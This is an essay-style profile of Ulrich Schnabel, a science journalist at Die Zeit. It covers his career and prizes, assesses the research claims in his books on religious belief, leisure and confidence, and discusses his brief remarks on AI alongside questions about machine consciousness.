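# Ulrich Schnabel, science editor at Die Zeit: career, books and reporting on the mind and AI

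## How did a physicist become a science editor at Die Zeit?

Ulrich Schnabel (born 1962) is a German science journalist and non-fiction author. He works in the science section, Wissen ("knowledge"), of Die Zeit, a national weekly newspaper based in Hamburg. He writes about subjects on the border between the natural sciences and the humanities. According to the Frankfurt Book Fair's profile, *Ulrich Schnabel*, these range from brain research and artificial intelligence to cosmology and religion, and he has been at the paper for over 25 years. Some of his books have become bestsellers, and he also works as a speaker, trainer and moderator.

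### The paper and its science section

German newspapers divide their newsrooms into departments called Ressorts, each with its own pages and head. Die Zeit's science Ressort is Wissen, and its articles can begin with subjects outside the laboratory. For example, in *Oscar für den Zauberer* ("An Oscar for the Wizard"), Dennis Bühler profiled Markus Gross, who makes steam, smoke and spray look real in films and was about to collect a prize for it in Beverly Hills. Bühler also reported on research by scientists from Disney and the Zurich university ETH, who wanted to know which features make a face look human, because people often find abstract figures more appealing than increasingly realistic ones. The answer might help surgeons who rebuild faces after accidents.

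The magazine Zeit Wissen, despite its name, is a separate publication with its own editor-in-chief. It comes out every two months, which is too seldom for news, as editor-in-chief Andreas Lebert explained in the foreword to *Woher weißt du das?* (2023), a book of questions and answers from the magazine. Lebert contrasted the magazine with classic science journalism, which takes its topics from research, such as new findings in virology or plasma physics. Zeit Wissen's writers find their topics in offices, gyms and failing marriages, then look for answers in science, among other places. They are less interested in a new method for determining genetic codes than in how people come across to their colleagues.

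The newspaper's science section is closer to the classic kind, though it has shared staff with the magazine. Christoph Drösser worked for the section from 1988 to 2015 and was the magazine's founding editor-in-chief from 2004 to 2006, according to Weltreporter's *Christoph Drösser*.

Schnabel is a Redakteur, a staff journalist who writes, commissions and edits articles. He does not run the newspaper, though an English reader of the book fair's profile might think so because "Redakteur" is usually translated as "editor". Nor does he head the science section, which Sibylle Anderl has led since January 2024, according to Berlin Science Week's *Sibylle Anderl* (2024).

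### From university to the newsroom

The fullest account of Schnabel's education is the short biography his publisher printed with *Die Vermessung des Glaubens* (2010), his book on the science of religious belief. He studied physics and Publizistik, the academic study of journalism and the media, in Karlsruhe and Berlin. Neither the publisher nor the book fair dates his studies, names a degree or gives the year he joined Die Zeit, and neither mentions a research career. So "physicist" describes his training, and he seems to have prepared for journalism at university rather than moved into it from research.

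Anderl, who now heads Schnabel's section, took longer to reach journalism. She studied physics and philosophy, earned a doctorate in astrophysics and researched star formation in Grenoble for some years before joining the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a national daily, in 2017. She started in its Feuilleton, the arts and ideas pages.

That detour reflects where science appears in the German press. Jürgen Kaube, a Feuilleton editor at the same daily, argued in *Wissen schafft Publikum* (2008), an issue of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences' journal Gegenworte, that findings in the life sciences, demography or climate research had often gained wide influence through the Feuilleton rather than through science journalism in the narrower sense. Schnabel also works between the two fields, but as a science journalist. His publisher highlighted religion and consciousness research as subjects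 of his articles for Die Zeit and the magazine GEO.

Schnabel himself has received two prizes for which a year is recorded. One is the Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize for science journalism, which the publishing group of that name gave him in 2006. The publisher's biography does not name the winning work. According to Verlagsgruppe Georg von Holtzbrinck's *Georg von Holtzbrinck Preis für Wissenschaftsjournalismus 2004* (2004), the group was about to award the prize for the tenth time. Each year it gave one award for print and one for electronic media, each worth 5,000 euros. One jury listed by the science news service idw combined scientists and journalists, among them the presidents of the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation, the editor-in-chief of the magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft and a science editor from public radio.

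The other prize was for *Die Vermessung des Glaubens*, which the popular science magazine Bild der Wissenschaft named its science book of the year for 2009. The publisher's biography also dates the book to 2009, but a library catalogue gives a copyright date of 2008, so the book probably came out in 2008 and won the prize the year after.

The Eduard-Rhein-Stiftung, a German foundation, gave Die Zeit's science section an award for sustained excellence in reporting on science, medicine and technology. The head of the section at the time received it on behalf of the editorial team. The citation praised the clarity of the texts and singled out the photographs and graphics.

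### An essay on time

The clearest example of how Schnabel writes alone about a physical subject is his short piece *Unsere wichtigste Zeit* ("Our Most Important Time"), on the website of Adlershof, the science and technology park in Berlin. He wrote it when his book *Muße* had just appeared, so it dates from about 2010.

Schnabel opens the essay by claiming, with mock seriousness, that the children's author Michael Ende gave the modern age some of its most astonishing science stories. In the Jim Knopf novels, Ende investigated the "sham giant" effect (a character looks bigger the farther away he stands), explained why the sea glows and invented the perpetual motion machine. Ende then wrote *Momo*, a novel about time, from which Schnabel takes the essay's central paradox: the harder people try to get hold of time, the more it escapes them, and the more of it they save, the less they have.

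He says science is in much the same position. Researchers can now measure time down to attoseconds, billionths of a billionth of a second, yet the longer they have worked on the concept, the more puzzling it has become. He cites the physicist Paul Davies, who considers a complete understanding of time one of the great challenges of the 21st century, and then lists open questions. How did time begin? Will it run forward for ever, or one day reverse along with the expansion of the universe? Why do the equations of physics still work when time runs backwards in them? Why does time as people feel it differ so much from time on the clock?

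Schnabel's physics training shows most in the next step. Einstein, who overturned the understanding of time in 1905, avoided defining it and said that time is what one reads off a clock. Schnabel asks what a clock actually shows. It displays a repeating movement, such as that of the planets, the seasons or a vibrating quartz crystal. So people measure time by motion and motion by time, and each concept depends on the other. He makes this good point in a few lines without a formula, but the circularity is less of a scandal than he suggests. Physicists agree on one very regular process as the standard, currently the radiation of the caesium atom, and check other clocks against it. This works well without a definition of time.

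His essay also leaves out entropy, the measure of disorder, which gives physicists at least a partial answer to the question about equations that run backwards. A broken cup does not reassemble itself because its pieces have vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. Physicists still don't know why the universe began in such an orderly state, but omitting entropy makes time seem a little more mysterious than it is.

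Schnabel then turns from physics to daily life, where he argues that the clock rules only by social agreement. On a desert island, with nobody else to keep the same time, the exact hour would lose all value. But the ticking of one's own life depends on no convention, and it will stop at a moment nobody knows. He concludes that the present is the only time people have, and returns at the end to Ende's line about saving.

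That ending does not follow from the physics. Schnabel has just brought in relativity, which doesn't support the idea of a single universal present, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. But by then he is talking about how to live, and he words the claim as one about the time that matters "for us". He uses the science to make readers less certain about an everyday word, which gives him an opening for his advice.

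### A critic of science publicity

About two years earlier, he had used a similar opening for a harder piece of journalism. His essay in Gegenworte is about Germany's Science Years, a publicity campaign that had devoted each year since 2000 to one field (physics first, mathematics in 2008) and cost the federal research ministry several million euros annually. He begins with a newspaper cartoon in which a civil servant groans that the Mozart Year is off because nobody understood the Einstein Year and it has to be repeated. Schnabel takes the joke seriously and asks whom the campaign is supposed to reach and what people remember from it.

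He looked for answers in the evaluation reports that the ministry itself had commissioned, which gives his criticism much of its force. The report on the 2004 Year of Technology found that the aims differed from document to document and in places contradicted each other, and that there was no binding concept paper. During the Year of Chemistry, researchers staffed a telephone hotline for the public. Most of them told the evaluators that they wanted to inform callers, and few were interested in what the callers thought. Even the Einstein Year, which drew more people than any before it, reached people who were already educated and interested.

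He thought all this rested on the mistaken theory that people who understand research will come to accept it. To argue against it, he cites John Durant, a British professor of the public understanding of science, and adds that in studies, people who know more about science tend to be more critical of disputed research. He does not name the studies, so this part of his argument is weaker than the rest. His example is strong, however. In 2001, the Year of the Life Sciences, Germany's dispute over embryonic stem cells was so bitter that some researchers needed police protection, but the official programme hardly touched the subject.

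Schnabel wanted scientists and citizens to debate on equal terms, including about ethics. He also wanted smaller local projects and more help for teachers, in whose classrooms, he said, every year is a science year. He gave the campaigns some credit too. German researchers who addressed a wide public had once risked being mocked by colleagues as "television professors", but by 2008 being able to explain their work counted in their favour.

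### The Wissen desk and the first weeks of Covid-19

In March 2020, Schnabel signed a new introduction in Hamburg for a later edition of his book *Zuversicht* (2018). In it, he describes how his own desk at *Die Zeit* had misjudged something that year.

The Wissen section reported on Covid-19 early, but Schnabel and his colleagues at first saw it as mainly a Chinese problem. They discussed whether the virus might spread, but could hardly imagine living under contact restrictions themselves a few weeks later. They first noticed the scale of the crisis in their work, because articles felt out of date almost as soon as they were written. Consequences that the desk discussed as remote theory at the start of a week had often become real by the end of it, which was difficult for a weekly paper. He remembers a half-joking conversation about whether to disinfect their keyboards and phones. A few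 days later they were all at home, trying to run the section by video conference.

He compares the world's reaction to that of bathers who calmly filmed the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as it approached. He argues that people are nearly blind to something new because it doesn't fit their experience, forces them to rethink faster than they are used to, and requires them to anticipate developments for which they have no model. Thinking, he writes, obeys the law of inertia and the gravity of habit.

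This is a convincing account of how the newsroom felt, and few journalists admitted such a misjudgement in print while the crisis was still growing. But it is too general as an explanation. If human brains cannot see such things coming, it is hard to say why some people warned early of a pandemic. There was also some precedent, since Schnabel himself compares the upheaval with the plague of the 14th century a few pages later.

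His conclusion about expertise is more modest and has held up better. He writes that nobody can really predict the course of the pandemic or its social, political and economic consequences, however many studies they read. He has little patience with people who know afterwards what everyone should have done. He thinks honesty requires admitting that in a crisis even the experts are highly uncertain about what lies ahead.

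## What do his books argue, and does the research support them?

Schnabel's best-documented books are *Die Vermessung des Glaubens* ("Measuring Faith"), on religious belief, *Muße* ("Leisure"), on the shortage of time, and *Zuversicht* ("Confidence"), on how people get through crises. In all three, he takes a question that matters outside the laboratory, gathers what researchers in several fields have found, and adds historical episodes or the stories of particular people. *Muße* and *Zuversicht* also contain advice. *Muße* ends with a short version for readers in a hurry, and *Zuversicht* with ten points of first aid for hopelessness.

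### Can science measure faith?

In *Die Vermessung des Glaubens*, Schnabel asks what science can find out about religious belief. The book's publisher complains that the public has spent decades going over the same proofs of God and their refutations. Meanwhile, researchers have begun to test what faith does and doesn't do. The publisher compares faith to a strong medicine that can heal or have devastating side effects.

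In 2020, Christina Harder turned part of the book into a teaching unit for older secondary pupils, with page references to Schnabel. The argument is against the idea that religion disappears once people learn to think scientifically. The Soviet Union campaigned against religion on a huge scale. It reopened monasteries as anti-religious museums, replaced church holidays with harvest festivals and a Day of Industry, and banned the printing of Bibles. It also promoted chess, in the belief that logical thinking made people immune to religion. Yet in a 1937 survey, a surprising number of Russians still ticked "believer". In the mid-1990s, 72 percent belonged at least nominally to the Russian Orthodox Church and under 19 percent called themselves unreligious, about the same as in countries without such a campaign.

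Harder adds the counterexample of the eastern German states, where most people consider themselves atheists and not religious after 40 years of Marxism-Leninism. The Russian figures are also hard to interpret, because nominal membership of a national church just after the Soviet collapse may reflect national identity as much as belief in God. The Soviet case therefore shows that a state can fail to stamp out religion, but not that every state must fail.

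To explain why belief is so persistent, Schnabel looks first at genes. The molecular biologist Dean Hamer had genetic data on more than 1,000 people from a study of smoking. He gave them 240 statements to measure "self-transcendence", roughly the capacity to feel part of something larger than oneself, and compared their scores with nine genes involved in the brain's chemical messengers. People with one variant of a gene called VMAT2 tended to score higher. VMAT2 became famous as the "God gene", a name that greatly overstates the finding. As Harder points out, Hamer had found a correlation with one facet of religion, and Hamer himself admitted that the gene explained very little of the variation between people.

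The twin research that Schnabel discusses is better evidence. In the 1980s, the psychologist Thomas Bouchard of the University of Minnesota studied adult twins raised apart since birth. He asked how important faith was to them, whether religious professions interested them and how much time they spent on worship or charitable work. Identical twins, who share practically all their genes, resembled each other more than fraternal twins, who share about half, as expected if genes matter. Bouchard estimated that affinity for religious matters is 40 to 50 percent heritable, while culture shapes the form that faith takes. Nicholas Martin and Lindon Eaves later got similar results for self-transcendence.

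That percentage, the heritability, is the share of the *differences* between people in a particular population that goes along with genetic differences. It does not mean that genes produce nearly half of anyone's faith. Heritability can also change when the environment does, so Bouchard's result is compatible with what happened in East Germany, where a whole population moved away from religion within two generations without any change in its genes.

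Schnabel then turns to researchers who think religion is a by-product of evolution. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues that several ordinary abilities together make people religious, rather than a single gene or faculty, and that each ability evolved for something else. People look for causes, suspect a living agent behind a rustling bush, and can imagine what is going on in another mind. These abilities make it easy to imagine an invisible mind without a body. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares religion to the redness of blood, which has no purpose of its own and follows from the chemistry of carrying oxygen. I find this the most persuasive part of the account, though it explains better why gods are easy to imagine than why some societies stop worshipping them.

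Laboratory work on religious experience was much weaker when the book came out. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger had reported that weak magnetic fields applied to the head could make people sense an invisible presence. Granqvist, Fredrikson and colleagues tested this in *Sensed presence and mystical experiences are predicted by suggestibility* (2005), a double-blind experiment in which neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew whether the field was on. The volunteers' suggestibility predicted their experiences, and the field made no difference. Persinger published a reply the same year. The few brain studies of religious experience had too few subjects for any significant conclusions, according to the theological article *Erschuf Gott das Gehirn oder das Gehirn Gott?* (2009) ("Did God Create the Brain or the Brain God?").

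The comparison with medicine raises the question of the placebo effect, the improvement some patients feel after a sham treatment. Harrington, in *The Placebo Effect*, describes how researchers came to see it as a powerful interaction of mind and body, and how it then entered disputes about religious healing, the health benefits of being religious and whether controlled trials can test prayer. If expectation alone can relieve pain, a believer may get better after praying whether or not God hears the prayer, so the recovery isn't evidence for or against God. Doctors, psychologists and theologians were still debating whether religion improves health, and under what conditions, when Klinkhammer and Tolksdorf introduced a volume on religious healing in *Einleitung*.

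On the existence of God, Schnabel quotes the psychologist Justin Barrett, who asks whether he should stop believing that his wife loves him if science could fully explain why he believes it. He obviously shouldn't, and Barrett is right that explaining a belief doesn't refute it. But he has plenty of other evidence about his wife. If a tendency to see agents everywhere would produce belief in gods whether or not any existed, then the fact that so many people believe is no longer evidence that they are right. The research takes away that argument for God's existence but leaves the question open.

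Schnabel warns unbelievers not to feel superior. He thinks people who give up religion often put their faith in an ideology or in a science that claims to explain everything, and that the same mental "belief machine" then makes their own limited view look like the only valid one. Mathias Schreiber wrote in the news magazine Der Spiegel that nobody could explain better, from a scientific point of view, why religion does not die out. That praise is fair for the account of how belief arises, but the prediction that religion will not die out is too confident.

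### Why does saved time disappear?

In *Muße*, Schnabel (2010) looks for the causes of the paradox of saved time from his Adlershof essay. He begins with a sentence about "the essential" that he never finishes, because his phone rings, the postman comes and an urgent email arrives.

He uses Muße to mean hours in which people feel in charge of their own time and do something for its own sake. That can include a good conversation, hiking, making music and even work, but not slumping exhausted in front of the television. Having nothing to do doesn't count either. He illustrates this well with the unemployed, who suddenly have plenty of time that feels empty and worthless to them, so the problem can't just be a shortage of hours.

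His first explanation is that technology saves time but also multiplies the things people could do with it. Economists call the value of the best alternative one gives up the opportunity cost, and having more alternatives makes the opportunity cost of an idle hour feel higher. His second is information overload. Schnabel notes that people watch what they eat but stuff their brains with whatever arrives, and he calls his book a kind of diet guide for the mind. His third is that a society that admires activity for its own sake treats doing nothing as waste, so people feel guilty when they rest.

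Schnabel counters this with research on sleep, daydreaming and meditation. He reports that brain researchers have found that the brain needs regular idle phases to remain stable. The book's publisher adds that these phases strengthen memory and are a precondition for creativity. There is strong evidence that sleep helps memory. The claim that idleness leads to brilliant ideas relies more on anecdotes, such as Newton looking at an apple in his garden, or the poet Saint-Pol-Roux, who hung a sign reading "Poet at work" on his door when he took a nap. These anecdotes leave out the idle time that led to nothing, which nobody records. Schnabel sensibly adds that hard study usually comes before the flash of insight.

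Later research has weakened one idea in the book. Schnabel devotes a section to the "muscle of willpower", a metaphor that the psychologist Roy Baumeister made popular. On this theory, self-control draws on a limited reserve, so resisting one temptation leaves less strength for the next. The theory was mainstream in 2010, but in 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment on it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Constant interruptions may well make concentration harder, but depleted willpower is no longer a safe explanation.

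Schnabel places little blame on individuals for the rush in their lives. He attacks time-management guides for suggesting that people who can't cope have only themselves to blame, which puts them under even more pressure. He sees the rush as a collective problem with roots in technology, social change, globalisation and changed religious ideas, and argues that any advice that ignores this must fail in the long run.

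His main example is Miriam Meckel, a professor of communication at St. Gallen. In 2007 she published a book on the happiness of being unreachable, urging readers to switch off regularly. Three years later she published another, about her own burnout. She had collapsed while answering a flood of emails and packing for a conference. Schnabel remarks, a little cynically, that her second book became a bestseller too, so even a burnout can be made into a success.

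Meckel's collapse is a vivid example, but it doesn't prove Schnabel's claim that individual advice fails because society is to blame. It shows that someone can know good advice and still not be protected by it. Perhaps she didn't follow the advice, or perhaps her work was exceptionally demanding. Supporting his claim would require comparing many people who tried the advice under different working conditions.

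Some of his other evidence has similar gaps. Schnabel shows that by 2008 mental illness had become the most common reason for early retirement in Germany, at 35.6 percent of cases. But a share also rises when other causes decline, and doctors may have become readier to diagnose depression. He also argues that the weekend closure of the stock exchange in October 2008 gave the authorities time to rescue the bank Hypo Real Estate. That is a good argument for closing stock exchanges at weekends, but it does little to support the case for leisure, because the rescuers worked that weekend. In a footnote he concedes that the rescue might not last, and the German state did take over the bank in 2009.

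Schnabel's remedies are more individual than his diagnosis. He recommends friends, more freedom at work and an "Odysseus strategy", named after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. In the last chapter, psychologists and behavioural researchers explain how to break habits. He could fairly reply that he never promised a universal recipe, and that people who run the system together can also change it together. Dobler and Riedl give him some support by describing Muße as a thoroughly social phenomenon that thinkers since antiquity have repeatedly considered a condition for good company. But changing the system requires people to agree on working hours, deadlines and who has to be reachable when, which a reader can't do alone.

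The publisher calls *Muße* a lasting bestseller. In October 2010, Schnabel received the Werner and Inge Grüter Prize for communicating science. His next book, *Was kostet ein Lächeln?* ("What Does a Smile Cost?", 2015), is about the power of emotions in society.

### Confidence and the three frogs

In *Zuversicht* (2018), Schnabel asks what keeps people going when their outward security collapses. He illustrates his answer with a parable about three frogs that fall into a pot of cream. The pessimist decides all is lost and drowns. The optimist is sure somebody will rescue them, waits, and drowns too. The third thinks the situation is difficult and all it can do is kick, so it kicks until the cream turns to butter, then jumps out.

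For Schnabel, confidence combines a clear view of how serious things are with the will to use whatever room for action remains. He admits that this isn't quite how Germans use the word. The Duden, the standard German dictionary, defines *Zuversicht* as firm trust that things will develop well, which sounds a lot like optimism. Schnabel appeals to the Old High German *zuofirsiht*, which meant looking ahead, whether the future was good or bad. He is proposing a better use for an old word, and his distinction between confidence and optimism is useful.

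The parable doesn't illustrate Schnabel's idea of confidence very well, though. He says explicitly that confidence allows for things ending badly, but in the story the right attitude leads to rescue. The third frog survives only because it fell into cream, and in a pot of water it would have drowned like the others. It would be more accurate to say that kicking is the best choice for a frog that doesn't know what it has fallen into.

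He is also unfair to optimists. In 2002 the psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer compared people who *expected* to succeed with people who *fantasised* about success. They followed, among others, graduates looking for work. Those with high expectations tried harder and did better, while those who fantasised applied for fewer jobs and received fewer offers. This supports Schnabel's warning that too much positive thinking is counterproductive, but it also means that many real optimists behave like his third frog.

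Schnabel doesn't always heed the warning himself. In the spring of 2020, the futurist Matthias Horx published an imaginary look back from that autumn, in which the pandemic had made people more polite and brought back reading and walking. Schnabel says this had little to do with research on the future, but he thinks such a vision can make the future it describes more likely. That may be true if people act on the vision, but Oettingen and Mayer's results suggest that enjoying it may also take the place of acting.

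Schnabel's most important psychological claim concerns negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad things than to good ones. In a foreword of December 2022, he traces it to evolution. An early human who overlooked a food source went hungry for a while, but one who overlooked a sabre-toothed tiger died. Journalists reinforce the bias, because bad news sells and a disaster fits into a headline more easily than slow progress. He gives the example of sexual murders. Each one causes outrage and makes the problem seem to grow, while hardly anyone hears that the number in Germany has been falling for years. He criticises the media for one-sided selection, not for lying, and says readers share the responsibility because they prefer such headlines.

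Later research largely supports him. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir (2019) measured the bodily reactions of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched news reports. Negative reports produced stronger reactions on average, but individuals differed a great deal. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same stories on its readers. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3 percent. The bias is real and affects what people read, but it is a modest average tendency, and Schnabel makes it sound like a reflex that every brain has.

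He leaves a tension between two of his claims unresolved. In the introduction of March 2020 he says that people underestimated Covid-19 because they are nearly blind to new dangers, and a few pages later that the brain automatically gives problems more attention. Both can be true if the bias only starts once somebody has recognised a threat, but then his advice depends on timing. Looking away from the news now and then, which he calls mental hygiene, is sensible for people who already know about the danger and can't stop reading about it, but it would have been bad advice in January 2020.

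Between chapters, Schnabel profiles people who did not give up, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the psychiatrist and concentration camp survivor Viktor Frankl, and Yacouba Sawadogo, who planted a forest. He says he includes these portraits because hardly anything moves people as much as a personal story, and because people need role models as well as clever analysis.

The portraits work as inspiration, but as evidence they can show only that something is possible. Hawking kept his spirits and his career despite severe paralysis, so paralysis doesn't rule out either. But he also lived with his disease for more than 50 years, while most patients die within a few, and no attitude is known to cause such long survival. The portraits leave out people who were just as confident but died early. Frankl saw this problem himself, and wrote of the concentration camps that the best had not returned.

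The portrait I trust most is a less famous one, from the 2022 foreword. Natalia Kovalenko fled Mariupol with her daughter, reached Berlin in March 2022 and within days asked a charity how she could help other refugees. She first worked on a video that answered newcomers' practical questions, such as how to access their money or register a child for school. This work led to a meeting place, Café Ukraine, which she helped run while living in a homeless shelter. Asked where she found the energy, she said that helping made her feel ground under her feet again. Acting seems to have given her confidence at least as much as confidence led her to act. Researchers could test that, for example by offering such work to some new arrivals earlier than to others.

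Kovalenko also said she had discovered how much community matters, the subject of another of his books, *Zusammen* ("Together"). According to the subtitle listed in LoveReading's *Audiobooks by Ulrich Schnabel*, the book is about how people can overcome global crises through public spirit.

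## How did AI enter his reporting on the brain and the mind?

The Frankfurter Buchmesse lists AI and brain research among Schnabel's subjects, but it gives no example of his work on AI and doesn't describe his opinions. He mentions AI briefly in the 2020 introduction to *Zuversicht*, where he is mainly concerned with ethical risk. He doesn't discuss there whether machines could be conscious, what AI shows about people or how governments should regulate it. If he has answered those questions, he most likely did so in his articles for Die Zeit.

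### A book about consciousness research

Schnabel was writing about the mind long before chatbots became popular. He and the science journalist Andreas Sentker wrote *Wie kommt die Welt in den Kopf?* ("How Does the World Get into the Head?", 1998), which is, according to its subtitle, a journey through the workshops of consciousness researchers. The 1998 paperback printing covered the 9th to 14th thousand copies, so about 8,000 were already in print.

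The book's catalogue entry lists brain research, neuropsychology and apes among its subjects. It does not list robots or AI, but catalogue entries name only a few subjects, so the book may still discuss them.

The question in the title can mean how a brain takes in information and uses it to act, or why any of this feels like something to the person whose brain it is. The philosopher David Chalmers called the second question the hard problem of consciousness in 1995. A robot with a camera also takes in information and acts on it, but we can't tell from that whether it feels anything.

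Neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes the mind, offers a case of a person using visual information without being aware of it. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He insisted that he saw nothing in one region of his visual field, yet when they asked him to guess, he pointed to lights there far more accurately than he would have by chance.

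Researchers who study apes have to work without such reports. In 1970, Gordon Gallup put red dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees that were used to mirrors. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks. This is good evidence that chimpanzees can recognise themselves but weaker evidence about what they feel, and an engineer could program a robot to pass a similar test.

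AI makes the problem harder because researchers usually rely on what people say about their experience. A language model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

People's impressions are not much help either. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his simple program that often turned their own statements into questions. They may have done so partly because people readily imagine minds, a tendency Boyer uses to explain belief in gods. That tendency would also make people poor judges of whether a chatbot is conscious.

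### The remark in *Zuversicht*

In the introduction to *Zuversicht*, Schnabel warns readers not to expect everything to go back to normal after the pandemic. He argues that even before Covid-19 the world was going through an epochal break that affected every part of society. He lists globalisation, the rise of new world powers, growing right-wing extremism and antisemitism, climate change, the extinction of species and rapid digitalisation. The last item on his list is scientific advances "from biotechnology to artificial intelligence", which he says carry ethical risks.

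Schnabel places AI among several upheavals in this passage but makes no argument about it. He doesn't name a risk, a system or a company, or say whether AI worries him more than biotechnology does. He wrote the passage in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it isn't evidence of his views on ChatGPT or later chatbots.

He then quotes the economist and management researcher Fredmund Malik, who predicted a new world in which almost everything people do would change, along with how and why they do it and, in a way, even who they are. Malik was describing the whole transformation, not making a specific claim about AI and human nature. His prediction is too vague to test, because he doesn't say in the quoted passage which changes would count or when they should arrive.

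Schnabel compares the upheaval with the shift from the Middle Ages to the modern era. The plague killed a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, and the authority of church and secular rulers suffered badly. New ways of thinking spread slowly, driven by inventions, discoveries and economic change, and a new social order emerged only after terrible conflicts such as the Thirty Years' War. Someone in the 15th century, he writes, could not have come close to describing modern life, and people today could describe the distant future no better.

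The comparison is a useful warning against confident forecasts, including Malik's, but a poor guide to how fast things might change now. The Thirty Years' War began more than 250 years after the plague reached Europe, so many other causes could have contributed to it. And people who have to decide what to do about a new technology need to know what it might do in the next few years, which is an easier question than what the distant future will look like.

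Schnabel himself concludes that the future is not inevitable. It depends on the choices people make now, and on whether they can develop a "positive utopia", an idea of the future worth living and fighting for. He is equally sceptical that progress takes care of itself. In his account, people in the modern era gradually replaced their trust in heaven with trust in their own abilities and in unstoppable progress. He grants that science and technology made much work easier, illness less threatening and people richer overall, but he rejects the assumption that such gains guarantee a good outcome.

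I think Schnabel is right that the future depends on today's choices, and this applies to AI as much as to any other technology. But it doesn't amount to a policy, because people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up can both agree with it. They disagree about which choices to make, and Schnabel doesn't say in this passage which ones he favors.

### Technology and mood

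In the last chapter of *Zuversicht*, Schnabel takes up the psychological question of why constantly looking at a smartphone makes people depressed. Later research suggests that "makes" is too strong. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. This link doesn't show which causes which, since unhappy teenagers may reach for their phones more often. Because the result is an average, it also doesn't rule out that a minority are harmed and would feel better with less screen time.

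In his essay on the Science Years, Schnabel calls for debate on equal terms, which is the closest he comes to a view on how society should handle risky science. That principle would give the public a say in decisions about AI, but it wouldn't settle whether governments should license powerful models, require companies to test them or leave them unregulated.
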